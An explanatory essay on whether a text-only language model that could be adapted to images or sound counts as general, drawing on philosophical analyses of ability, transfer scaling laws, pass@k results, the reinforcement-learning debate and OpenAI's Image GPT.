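# Latent and Demonstrated Ability: Whether a Model That Could Handle New Modalities Counts as General

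## The dispute and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so it can answer a typed question, producing the answer a few letters at a time. Early models accepted only text. Developers have since extended them, or built successors, to take images, speech and video. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least nine kinds of data for which general-purpose systems exist, including robot actions, proteins and music. People had to do work for each extension. A general model is one that is broadly competent, including on problems its designers did not prepare it for. Critics see the need for this extra work as a sign that the original model was not general, while defenders say that nobody had yet connected it to other kinds of data.

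### The argument and the reply

In outline, the critic argues as follows.

1. A general system copes with new kinds of problem.
2. This system fails on images or sound until someone reformats them.
3. Therefore this system is not general.

The dispute depends largely on what "copes" means. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, set a demanding standard. He complained that AI systems could not repurpose themselves for new tasks "without significant involvement from human researchers", and reserved the term "broad generalization" for systems that handle a wide category of tasks with no further human help. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, applied a similar standard to the models of early 2026, which in their view still depend on people to frame tasks and to check and correct the results. Neither work is mainly about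 images. *The Inherent Limitations of GPT-3*, from Last Week in AI, addresses them more directly. It argues that the text-only model OpenAI released in 2020 is limited because "text alone is clearly not that general", since so much of what people do involves pictures, video and sound.

The reply has the same shape.

1. The system fails on images or sound because they arrive in a format it does not accept, or because its training data contained too little of them.
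2. People can supply the format or the data without inventing a different kind of system.
3. Therefore the failure does not show that the system lacks generality.

This conclusion is weaker than it may look. It blocks the critic's inference, but it does not establish that the system is general.

Nando de Freitas, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, gave a well-known version of the reply in May 2022. An opinion piece in The Next Web had compared Gato, a DeepMind network for text, images and robot control, to a games console that stores 600 games. De Freitas answered, "It's all about scale now!" and listed what remained to be done, including "more modalities, INNOVATIVE DATA". On this view, adding a missing kind of input is one of the remaining engineering tasks. The columnist still disagreed, arguing that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training.

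Readers argued over the same point in an online discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's paper on Gato. One commenter was willing to count adding newly encoded training data as a form of flexible learning, but conceded that this was "cheating", since the system was not learning purely by itself. The commenter thought this mattered little to anyone building a product. Another objected that if people scaled Gato up by adding demonstrations of new tasks, most of the intelligence gained would be in the demonstrations. That objection is strong when the added data record an expert's every move, but weaker when the data are ordinary photographs, which contain no ready-made skill to copy.

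Some critics go further and deny that people can always supply a suitable format. In his 2025 Gradient essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel argues that many physical problems, such as untying a knot or repairing a car, cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols, and that joining separately built modalities produces a patchwork. If he is right, the reply fails for those problems, even if it works for photographs.

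### How a photograph becomes a sequence of numbers

Suppose a user has a text-only language model and a photograph of a bicycle leaning against a blue door, and wants to know what the photograph shows.

When a user types "What does this photograph show?", the software first splits the sentence into tokens, the items in the sequence that a model reads or writes. A text token is a word or part of a word, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network's input layer uses a table to convert each number into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Further layers combine these vectors by multiplication and addition. The output layer then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

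The architecture is the design of this network before training, including the number and kinds of layers and how they connect. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose layers let each position in the sequence draw on information from other positions. The weights are numbers, set during training, that the network multiplies its inputs by. Two networks can have the same architecture but different weights.

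Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, checks the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes the loss, a measure of error, as −log *p*. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data.

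A computer already stores the photograph as numbers, in a grid of pixels with three numbers each for red, green and blue. At a modest resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph has 150,528 numbers, which a program can read row by row as a single sequence. Engineers usually shorten the sequence by cutting the picture into patches. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 patches of 768 numbers each. If *x* is the list of numbers in one patch, an input layer can compute *Ex*, where *E* is a table of weights chosen so that the result has the same length as a word's vector. The photograph of the bicycle then enters the network as 196 tokens. Sound works similarly, since a recording is a long list of air pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second.

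The middle layers don't require vectors to come from words, which is why the defender thinks of images as a matter of format. The other side can point out that training fitted the weights to vectors that did come from words, so the network may not be able to use a vector from another source, even if it has the right length.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or robot movements. The boundaries between modalities are not always clear. In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) compare a text file with a screenshot of the same sentence. A person reads both by eye, but a computer needs very different programming to extract the sentence from each. They propose to settle such cases by the task. Transcribed speech counts as text if the task needs only the words, but the transcript lacks information the task needs if intonation or hesitation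 matters. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, some participants held that even GPT-3's training data were already multimodal because they mixed prose, tables and computer code.

Parcalabescu and her colleagues also grant that language could describe every detail of a landscape, given infinite time. So some text format for the bicycle always exists, and the practical question is how much of the picture a text of usable length can keep.

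### Five changes that "it could do it" may refer to

Demonstrated ability is measured success on a task in the form given. By that standard, the text-only model cannot describe the bicycle. Latent ability is success that a model would achieve only after a stated change, and philosophers disagree about when such conditional success counts as an ability. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (2024), a review of the field, includes both kinds in the ultimate goal, a single model that can perform "(or easily adapt to perform)" diverse multimodal tasks. The parenthesis covers anything from a reworded question to months of training.

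The smallest change is to the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Someone writes a short script that prints the pixel values as digits and pastes them above the question. The model's weights stay the same, and no other program interprets the picture. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words by Last Week in AI's estimate, and the bicycle photograph would need more than seventy times as many even at one token per number. A colour picture 26 pixels square would just fit, with twenty tokens left for the question. Later models accept far longer inputs. Success with this method would be a defender's best evidence, because it adds only the photograph in another notation.

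An outside converter is a separate program that turns the photograph into a form the model already accepts, usually text. A captioning program might produce "a bicycle leaning against a blue door", which the language model then rewords for the user. For sound, the converter might be a speech recogniser such as Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, according to *Natural Language Processing* (2026). The language model is unchanged, but the converter has its own weights, which were trained on pictures. How much credit the language model deserves depends on the question. If the user asks what the photograph shows, the converter has done nearly all the work. If the user asks how to secure the bicycle against theft, the language model contributes a good deal. If the user asks whether the front tyre is flat, the caption doesn't contain the answer, and the language model would need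 some way to query the converter again.

Engineers can also attach new input and output layers to a frozen network, one whose weights they hold fixed while they train small added parts. For the bicycle, they would add the table *E* described above and train it on photographs with captions until the vectors it produces lead the frozen network to the right words. The old output layer can be kept if the answer is in words, but a network that must draw pictures needs a new one. In a network of seven billion weights that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, *E* has about three million weights, less than 0.05 per cent of the total. Only *E* has learned from images, so the count of weights does not show that the frozen network could already do nearly the whole task, or settle which of the two is responsible for the success.

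Further training of the network removes the restriction by letting the old weights change too. The engineers train it on pictures and captions, and the resulting model answers the question about the bicycle directly. Strictly, it is a different model from the one that failed. It keeps much of the earlier model but may also have lost something, since training on one modality can worsen results in another, an effect called interference. A defender who says "it could do it" and means this kind of change is making a claim about what the model could become.

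The largest change is to train a new copy of the architecture from scratch. The engineers keep the design but discard every weight and train on images, so the new network uses nothing the original model had learned. It might learn to label the photograph "bicycle", but it could not read the user's question unless its training also included text.

This order reflects how much of the original model remains, and keeping more of it can cost more. A converter is cheap for the person who downloads it only because someone else has already paid to train it.

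### Architecture, model and system

Each of these changes supports a claim about one of three different things, and people call all three "general".

An architecture can do nothing without trained weights. A transformer with random weights, for example, cannot answer questions about bicycles in any format. Calling an architecture general means that training can turn copies of it into competent models of many kinds, and the natural test is to train a new copy from scratch. A trained model is one particular set of weights in one architecture. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* made its claim about a trained model, reporting that "the same network with the same weights" plays video games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm. A whole system includes the model, its converters and, if defined broadly, the engineers who maintain them.

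Arguments can easily shift between a trained model and its architecture. *Gato's Generalisation*, an online essay written in reply to DeepMind, objects that the single name "Gato" covered the techniques, the architecture and the trained networks. The essay would accept "generalist" for the architecture but calls the trained network only "multi-purpose". *WebLINX* (2024), a paper on programs that navigate websites, lists a text-only model's inability to describe images as a limitation of "architectures" and adds that later multimodal work could address it. If a critic says that a text-only model is not general, and a defender replies that the same architecture learns well from pixels, both statements may be true, but the defender has not addressed the critic's claim.

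The defender has a stronger case when the whole system is judged. A language model joined to a captioning program answers the question about the bicycle, and the reformatting happens inside the system. People also rely on converters. Parcalabescu and colleagues point out that human eyes cannot detect infrared light and that night-vision equipment shifts it into the visible range, yet nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. A critic can answer that people invented night-vision equipment themselves, whereas engineers had to build the model's converter. This objection is weaker if the model can write and run programs, because it may then be able to build the converter without help.

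Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success in situations that the system itself has not met before, from developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. He notes that the two coincide once the developer counts as part of the system. A photograph is new to a text-only model but not to the engineers, who chose the size of the patches, collected the captioned pictures and knew what a right answer would look like. A defender who counts the engineers as part of the system can therefore claim that the system can handle photographs, but not that photographs were a new kind of problem for it.

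## When an ability that has not been shown counts as one

### The grammarian and the pianist

In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle considers two people who could, in some sense, use grammar but are not doing so. One has never studied it and merely belongs to a species that can learn it, while the other has studied it but is thinking of something else. Aristotle contrasts both with someone who is exercising the knowledge by recognising a particular letter as an A. The untaught person needs instruction before she can do this, while the grammarian only has to begin, provided nothing external prevents her. People use "could" for both kinds of ability, as when they say of a boy, and also of a grown man, that he could command an army.

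Modern philosophers further divide a trained person's abilities into general and specific ones. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns nearby. Ben has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability to swim here and now. Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to use it. A pianist in a house without a piano likewise has only the general ability to play.

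The defender and the critic would disagree about whether a text-only model already has the ability to recognize a dog barking in a recording. The defender compares the model to a pianist without a piano, because it has the skill and lacks only an input layer or a notation. The critic compares it to someone who has never had a lesson. With people, providing a piano would settle the question, because a pianist could play it at once. If a user pastes the recording into the prompt as digits and the model identifies the dog, the defender is right. If the model can identify the dog only after engineers have trained it on thousands of labelled recordings, it looks more like the person who had never had a lesson.

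Some cases fall between the two. A pianist new to the organ will fumble with the pedals and need some hours of practice, though far fewer than a beginner. Similarly, the text-only model can already describe barking at length and may lack only a link between those descriptions and the numbers in the recording. In such cases, the useful question is how much practice the existing skill saved.

### What it means for a model to try

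In 1912, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed that a person can do something if she would do it were she to choose to. Later writers replaced "choose" with "try". Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

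To make this exact, they identify the model with its architecture and weights. The prompt, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the procedure that picks each next token, and everything else around the model count as background conditions. A model is then able to do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

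The definition's reliability requirement excludes UNIFORM, an imaginary program that picks every token at random and so has a minute chance of producing any answer. The definition also allows any suitable background conditions, so a badly worded prompt does not count against a competent model, just as poor lighting does not remove an antiques expert's ability to spot a forged vase. The clause about explanation excludes coincidence. If a user tells a model to print 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

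Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying, which makes no claim about will or intention. An output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. For addition, the tester might change 23 to 24, and separately replace the plus sign with the word "plus". The model told to print 57 fails the first check. A model that passes the test but gets the sum wrong has tried and failed. They acknowledge that the test is limited, since in translation almost any change of wording matters, and no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. They think researchers may sometimes have to look inside the network.

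The test is easy to apply to the barking dog. If a model is trying to identify the sound, its answer should change when a bell replaces the bark, but not when the volume drops slightly. A text-only model that replies "a dog" to both the bark and the bell is not trying to identify the sound. Harding and Sharadin recommend that testers discard outputs that are not attempts and score the rest, which may leave nothing to score here. They advise caution about any capability claim where the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

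Their treatment of prompts supports the defender. They suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly get a model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. Neither changes what the model can do. So if a text-only model succeeds with a photograph or recording written out as digits, the success counts as the original model's.

Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights, which produces a new model under Harding and Sharadin's definition. The same goes for attaching a trained input layer. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. They add in a footnote that if a model can be fine-tuned for a task with very little compute, this is indirect evidence that the original could already do the task, and that the compute needed might measure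 how hard the ability is to elicit. This footnote matters more than the main definition for disputes about new modalities, but it gives no threshold for "very little".

An old objection also applies to this analysis. Keith Lehrer imagined a man, called Larry in Kittle's retelling, with a pathological aversion to red sweets. If Larry tried to take one he would succeed, but he cannot bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Harding and Sharadin describe a parallel case in which safety training is so perfect that no prompt ever gets a language model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. A text-only model that never responds to the content of a recording raises the same difficulty, because "it would succeed if it tried" is then a claim about something that never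 happens.

Harding and Sharadin cite a repair by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action practically available to the agent would, if tried, bring about the result. For a language model, availability would depend on how probable the relevant outputs are. Kittle argues that this repair does not escape Lehrer's objection. He also objects that analyses based on trying fit badly with things that cannot try, such as a particle detector that is able to detect the Higgs boson. His second objection matters less here, because the behavioural test requires only a pattern of responses. The first is a real problem, because a defender who relies on "if it tried" still has to show that the model can try.

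### Why the permitted change needs a limit

If the stated change may include any amount of training, almost every large network has a latent ability to recognise barking, since engineers could keep training it until it succeeded, overwriting all its old weights in the process. Some people defend a similar claim about architectures, on the ground that they can in principle learn anything computable. But the claim is trivial when made about a trained model, because it would be just as true of a network with random weights and so doesn't depend on anything the model learned from its original training.

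An informative claim about a latent ability therefore has to state which weights may change, how much data and computing the engineers may use, and whether the new data contain the answers. Success within tight limits can still mislead if the task is easy, because an untrained network might learn it just as fast. Researchers have several ways to check how much of the ability the model had before the extra training.

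The most direct test of what earlier training contributed is to give an untrained network the same extra training. Engineers take two copies of one architecture, one with weights from earlier training and one with random weights. They attach the same new layers, if any, and train both on the same data for the same number of steps. If the copies perform equally well, the earlier training contributed nothing that the experiment could detect. If the pre-trained copy does better, the difference measures how much the earlier training helped. Experiments on frozen text-trained networks depend on this control, since new layers can learn a good deal without help from the pre-trained weights.

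How much a model's earlier training appears to help can depend on when the comparison takes place. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a GPT language model with 12 billion weights on 164 short programming problems, and it solved none at the first attempt. After training on 100 billion tokens, the resulting model, OpenAI's Codex, which is designed to write programs, solved 28.8 per cent. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that starting from a pre-trained language model made learning faster but did not improve the final result. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that it made the earlier training redundant. The rise in score therefore does not by itself show that training on code brought out what GPT had already learned. GPT's weights would have seemed valuable early in training, even though they contributed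 nothing to the final score.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, turned this comparison into a quantity. They trained transformers of many sizes on programs in the language Python. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first learned from English text. For each pre-trained network they asked how much additional Python an untrained network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python data were scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

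T = A × F^α × N^β

Here *T* is the effective data transferred and *F* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. *N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and positions. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were *A* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a *T* of about 140 million characters, or about 475 times the Python in its training data. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate an example with the same sizes in which the measured figure was nearer 1,000 times, so the formula is right only to within a factor of about two. With either figure, a defender could say with some precision that learning English had replaced much of the Python data the network would otherwise have needed.

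Because α is small, the benefit grows more slowly than the data. With ten times as much Python, *T* grows by only about half, so its ratio to the real data falls to roughly a seventh of what it was. Larger networks gain more, with *T* growing by a factor of 2.4 when the number of weights increases tenfold. Pre-training can also do harm. Networks with about a million weights and plenty of Python did better when they started from scratch. The researchers called this effect ossification, as if the earlier training had set the weights too firmly to adapt.

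Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, which shares words and punctuation with English, so their constants can't be used to estimate transfer to images or sound. Their measure is also based on loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a network can complete a task. Still, the measure replaces the claim that a model "could do it with a little more training" with a number that a critic can check, and that number may be close to zero or negative.

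### Success within *k* attempts

Both methods so far involve training. A third leaves the weights alone and gives the model more attempts. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. The score called pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

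pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent. Its pass@10 is 9.6 per cent, its pass@100 is 63 per cent and its pass@256 is 92 per cent. Someone who tested it once would probably conclude that it could not solve the problem.

Testers don't know *p*, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues therefore generate *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a correct one:

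pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items from *a*. With ten attempts of which two are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent, whereas the simpler formula with *p* = 0.2 would give 49 per cent. For a whole test, the researchers average over the problems. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of its programming problems with one attempt and 70.2 per cent within 100. The difference is latent ability in a precise sense, because it appears under a stated change, namely 99 more attempts and a program that recognises a right answer.

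If *k* has no limit, pass@k becomes trivial again, because UNIFORM succeeds at everything given enough attempts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of hitting one particular 100-token answer is about one in 10^470, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Guessing is a bigger problem when answers are short. On a question with ten possible answers, blind guessing has a pass@50 above 99 per cent. Pass@k also conflicts with Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success. By that definition, a model that is right once in 256 attempts has at best shown a hint of a capability.

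### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a popular form of training, gives language models new reasoning ability or makes existing ability easier to reach. In this training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the successful solutions more probable and the failures less so. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. The model before this training is called the base model.

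Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 821 competition problems.

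| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Both columns can be right. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@256 is nearly 100 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

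Yue and colleagues checked whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. On a set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained successor solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed four that the base model could solve and solved one that the base model could not. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised scores no matter how many attempts were allowed.

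Yue and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for "no expansion" than for "shrinkage". With three other training algorithms, pass@256 on the same 821 problems ended slightly above the base model's 69.1 per cent, at 69.2 for two of them and 69.7 for the third. They also left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually surpass the base model.

One reply, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), holds that longer and more carefully controlled training does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists this finding among the more optimistic results. Longer training alone can't explain it, because more steps made pass@256 worse in the table above. The case for ProRL therefore has to rest on how the training is controlled.

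Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide gains on individual problems. They followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. They attribute these losses to continued training on problems the model could already solve. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

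This shows that reinforcement learning can extend the set of problems a model solves in 256 attempts, but it is weaker evidence of new ability. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so many of the "unsolved" problems are ones it can solve, but rarely. When all eight attempts at a problem fail during training, there is no right answer to reinforce, so training can only make the wrong answers less probable. If that is enough to bring out correct solutions, the model was probably already close to producing them. Some of the gain also has nothing to do with reasoning, because the base model's scores improved when the researchers relaxed the rule about where in the response the answer had to appear.

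*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how small improvements can look like a new ability. In a chain of reasoning, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each of ten steps right 50 per cent of the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will solve it in about a third of attempts. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already take, but a problem that looked out of reach now looks fairly easy.

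Having all the steps is not always enough, however. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on strings of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models but raised the third to 48 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. Training one of the unsuccessful models on 100 worked combinations gave it a pass@1 of 6 per cent, which reinforcement learning raised to 45.

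Other experiments also show that the starting point matters, but their results differ on what it must contain. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, report that reinforcement learning builds new combined strategies once a model has mastered the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no gain on combined problems when the earlier training had included no combinations. Qu's result suggests that these findings can be reconciled if improvement depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training, which separate skills make more likely but do not guarantee.

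This happens because the usual algorithm scores each attempt by how far its reward exceeds the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoided this with a rule that still penalises failures when all attempts fail. Cai and colleagues used a stronger model instead. In each of three rounds, they had it write solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of what the learner could solve, trained the learner on these, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the five base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because 20 problems a round is so little teaching, the result suggests that the base models were already close to solving such problems. But the stronger model did supply solutions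 to problems the learners had not solved, so part of the gain came from its help.

The dispute therefore has no single answer for all models and tasks, as Qu argues, and the evidence comes largely from small open models working on mathematics and code. It still helps in grading evidence about latent ability. Reinforcement learning that marks each attempt right or wrong gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, so success after a modest amount of it is strong evidence about the weights the model started with. Success after training on captioned photographs is weaker evidence, since every caption supplies part of the answer. Reinforcement learning also needs something to reward. If a text-only model's answers bear no relation to the digits of a recording, it will earn rewards only by lucky guesses, even if it can write a lot about what was recorded.

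## Image GPT: a language architecture retrained on pixels

In 2020 OpenAI tested whether an architecture designed for text could learn from images. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to train new models to predict pixels. These models, called Image GPT or iGPT, started from random weights, so they contained nothing GPT-2 had learned from text.

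### From photograph to sequence

Chen and colleagues first shrank each picture to 32, 48 or 64 pixels a side to save memory. A transformer layer compares every position with every other, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length. GPT-2 read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while the bicycle photograph contains 150,528 numbers. The photograph's table of comparisons would have been about 20,000 times as large as GPT-2's, and even one layer would not have fitted on a graphics processor. The researchers went no lower than 32 pixels because people's ability to recognise pictures drops quickly below that size.

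They then used a clustering algorithm to reduce the colours to a 9-bit palette of 512, and replaced each pixel's three colour values with the number of the nearest palette colour. This shortened a picture of 32 by 32 pixels from 3,072 tokens to 1,024, exactly the length of GPT-2's context window.

Next they unrolled the pixels into a line, row by row from the top left, and trained the network to predict each one from those before it. The probability that the network assigns to a whole picture is the product of its predictions:

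p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The loss is the same as for text, but the vocabulary consists of 512 colours instead of tens of thousands of pieces of words.

Nothing in the architecture encodes that the line of pixels was once a square. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the pixel directly above another is 32 places earlier in the sequence, and the network had to learn from examples that this position matters. Most image networks of the time instead had the importance of neighbouring pixels built in, because they used convolutions, layers that apply the same small filter across the whole picture.

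Chen and colleagues used GPT-2's code almost unchanged, apart from how they set the initial random weights. They trained three models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without the category labels. They trained a fourth, larger model, iGPT-XL, on ImageNet plus 100 million photographs from the web. Given the top half of a picture, the models could fill in a plausible bottom half, one pixel at a time.

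### What the probe found

Image GPT outputs only colours, so it cannot label a picture as a frog. To test whether it had learned to tell frogs from ships, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. They ran labelled pictures through the network, averaged each picture's vectors at one layer over all positions, and fitted the classifier to those averages while keeping the network's weights fixed.

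On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a probe of iGPT-L classified 96.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for SimCLR, a leading specialised method. ImageNet was harder, as the table shows.

| Model | Layers | Weights | Picture size | ImageNet probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 24 | 76 million | 32 × 32 | 41.9 |
| iGPT-M | 36 | 455 million | 32 × 32 | 54.5 |
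| iGPT-L | 48 | 1.4 billion | 32 × 32 | 60.3 |
| iGPT-L | 48 | 1.4 billion | 48 × 48 | 65.2 |
| iGPT-XL | 60 | 6.8 billion | 64 × 64 | 68.7 |

Combining five layers of iGPT-XL raised the last figure to 72.0 per cent. SimCLR reached 76.5 per cent with 375 million parameters, though it used full-resolution images.

The most useful layers were in the middle of the network. Using the final layer instead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers assemble a description of the whole picture, which the later layers use to predict one pixel. If so, the information about categories was a by-product of predicting pixels, and researchers had to search for the layer that held most of it.

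The network's training on pixels probably contributed more to the CIFAR-10 result than the probe's training on labelled pictures. The probe has only about 15,000 weights, and with just four labelled pictures per category it still scored 73.2 per cent, where guessing would give 10. Its accuracy also rose as the network got better at predicting pixels during training. The probe contributed more to the 72.0 per cent on ImageNet, where it had about 15 million weights and a very large set of labels to learn from.

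### "Without additional engineering"

In its announcement, OpenAI reasoned that a transformer can be applied to any type of data "without additional engineering", since all data can be written as sequences of bytes. The claim is fair for the network's layers, because the researchers deliberately left out convolutions, two-dimensional position codes and other devices that earlier work had used for images. The claim is much less accurate for the experiment as a whole.

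The models read palette numbers rather than bytes, and people designed the palette knowing that a picture consists of coloured dots and that 512 colours are enough to keep it recognisable. People also chose the size of the pictures, cropped them at random to vary the training data, and filtered the web photographs for similarity to ImageNet. Then they added a classifier and looked for the best layer to attach it to. None of this taught the network what a frog looks like. Shrinking the pictures even seems to have removed useful information, since accuracy rose from 60.3 to 65.2 per cent at the higher resolution. But these steps made the computation feasible and the results measurable, so the reported result depended on them.

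In the abstract of the original 2020 conference paper, Chen and colleagues reported 69.0 per cent on ImageNet after replacing the pixels with the output of a VQ-VAE, a separate network that learns to compress pictures into a short code. Such compressors normally use convolutions, so this step reintroduced the kind of built-in knowledge that the main experiment had avoided. The revised paper reached 72.0 per cent without the compressor, using its largest model and the extra photographs.

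Leaving out knowledge of images greatly increased the computing needed for training. OpenAI estimated that training iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one day's work by a graphics processor then common in data centres. That was roughly 36 times the 70 or so V100-days needed by MoCo, a specialised method with similar accuracy. MoCo learns by matching altered copies of the same photograph, which builds in the assumption that cropping or recolouring a picture does not change what it shows. OpenAI said Image GPT used more computing in place of such hand-coded knowledge. It called the model a proof of concept and ruled out practical use.

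Later work suggests that meeting a higher standard takes more training. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) returned to next-pixel prediction at Google DeepMind with transformers of up to 449 million weights. They found that pixels followed regular scaling laws, as text does, but that the best balance of data to weights used 10 to 20 times as many tokens per weight as for text. They attribute this to how little a single pixel conveys. A grey dot could belong to a cat, a car or the sky, whereas the word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing.

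Yan and colleagues' scaling laws predicted 46.39 per cent on ImageNet for a run with five times more computing, and the measured result was 46.41. The same curves reach about 80 per cent at 10^24 arithmetic operations. Two established methods get comparable results with between 2 and 5 times 10^20, so the general method would need thousands of times as much computing. Yan and colleagues expect such runs to become feasible within five years, because computing budgets are growing fast and the internet has plenty of pictures. But the 80 per cent forecast assumes nearly 3,000 times the computing of their largest run, and they tested nothing above 64 by 64 pixels. Meanwhile, most researchers have moved to patches or learned compressors, which shorten the sequence but require more engineering for images.

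### Whether the result showed that the architecture is general

Readers immediately disagreed about what Image GPT had shown. The person who started one online discussion saw it as further evidence against the view that GPT-3, released weeks earlier, had no real understanding of the world. To them, the architecture seemed capable and general, whatever it did internally. They did not expect it to reach human-level intelligence unaided, but thought its success made it more likely that similar designs would work on many more kinds of task. Another reader was surprised to learn that OpenAI had not put convolutional layers in front of the transformer, as they had assumed.

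A critic replied that whether GPT-3 understands anything has little bearing on whether Image GPT does, because the two models share an architecture but not weights. The critic doubted that the claim was that the architecture reasons regardless of its weights. If the claim was that the architecture can get good results on an arbitrary task, the critic objected that each task would need a huge dataset and a long training run, and saw no reason to call that reasoning or general intelligence.

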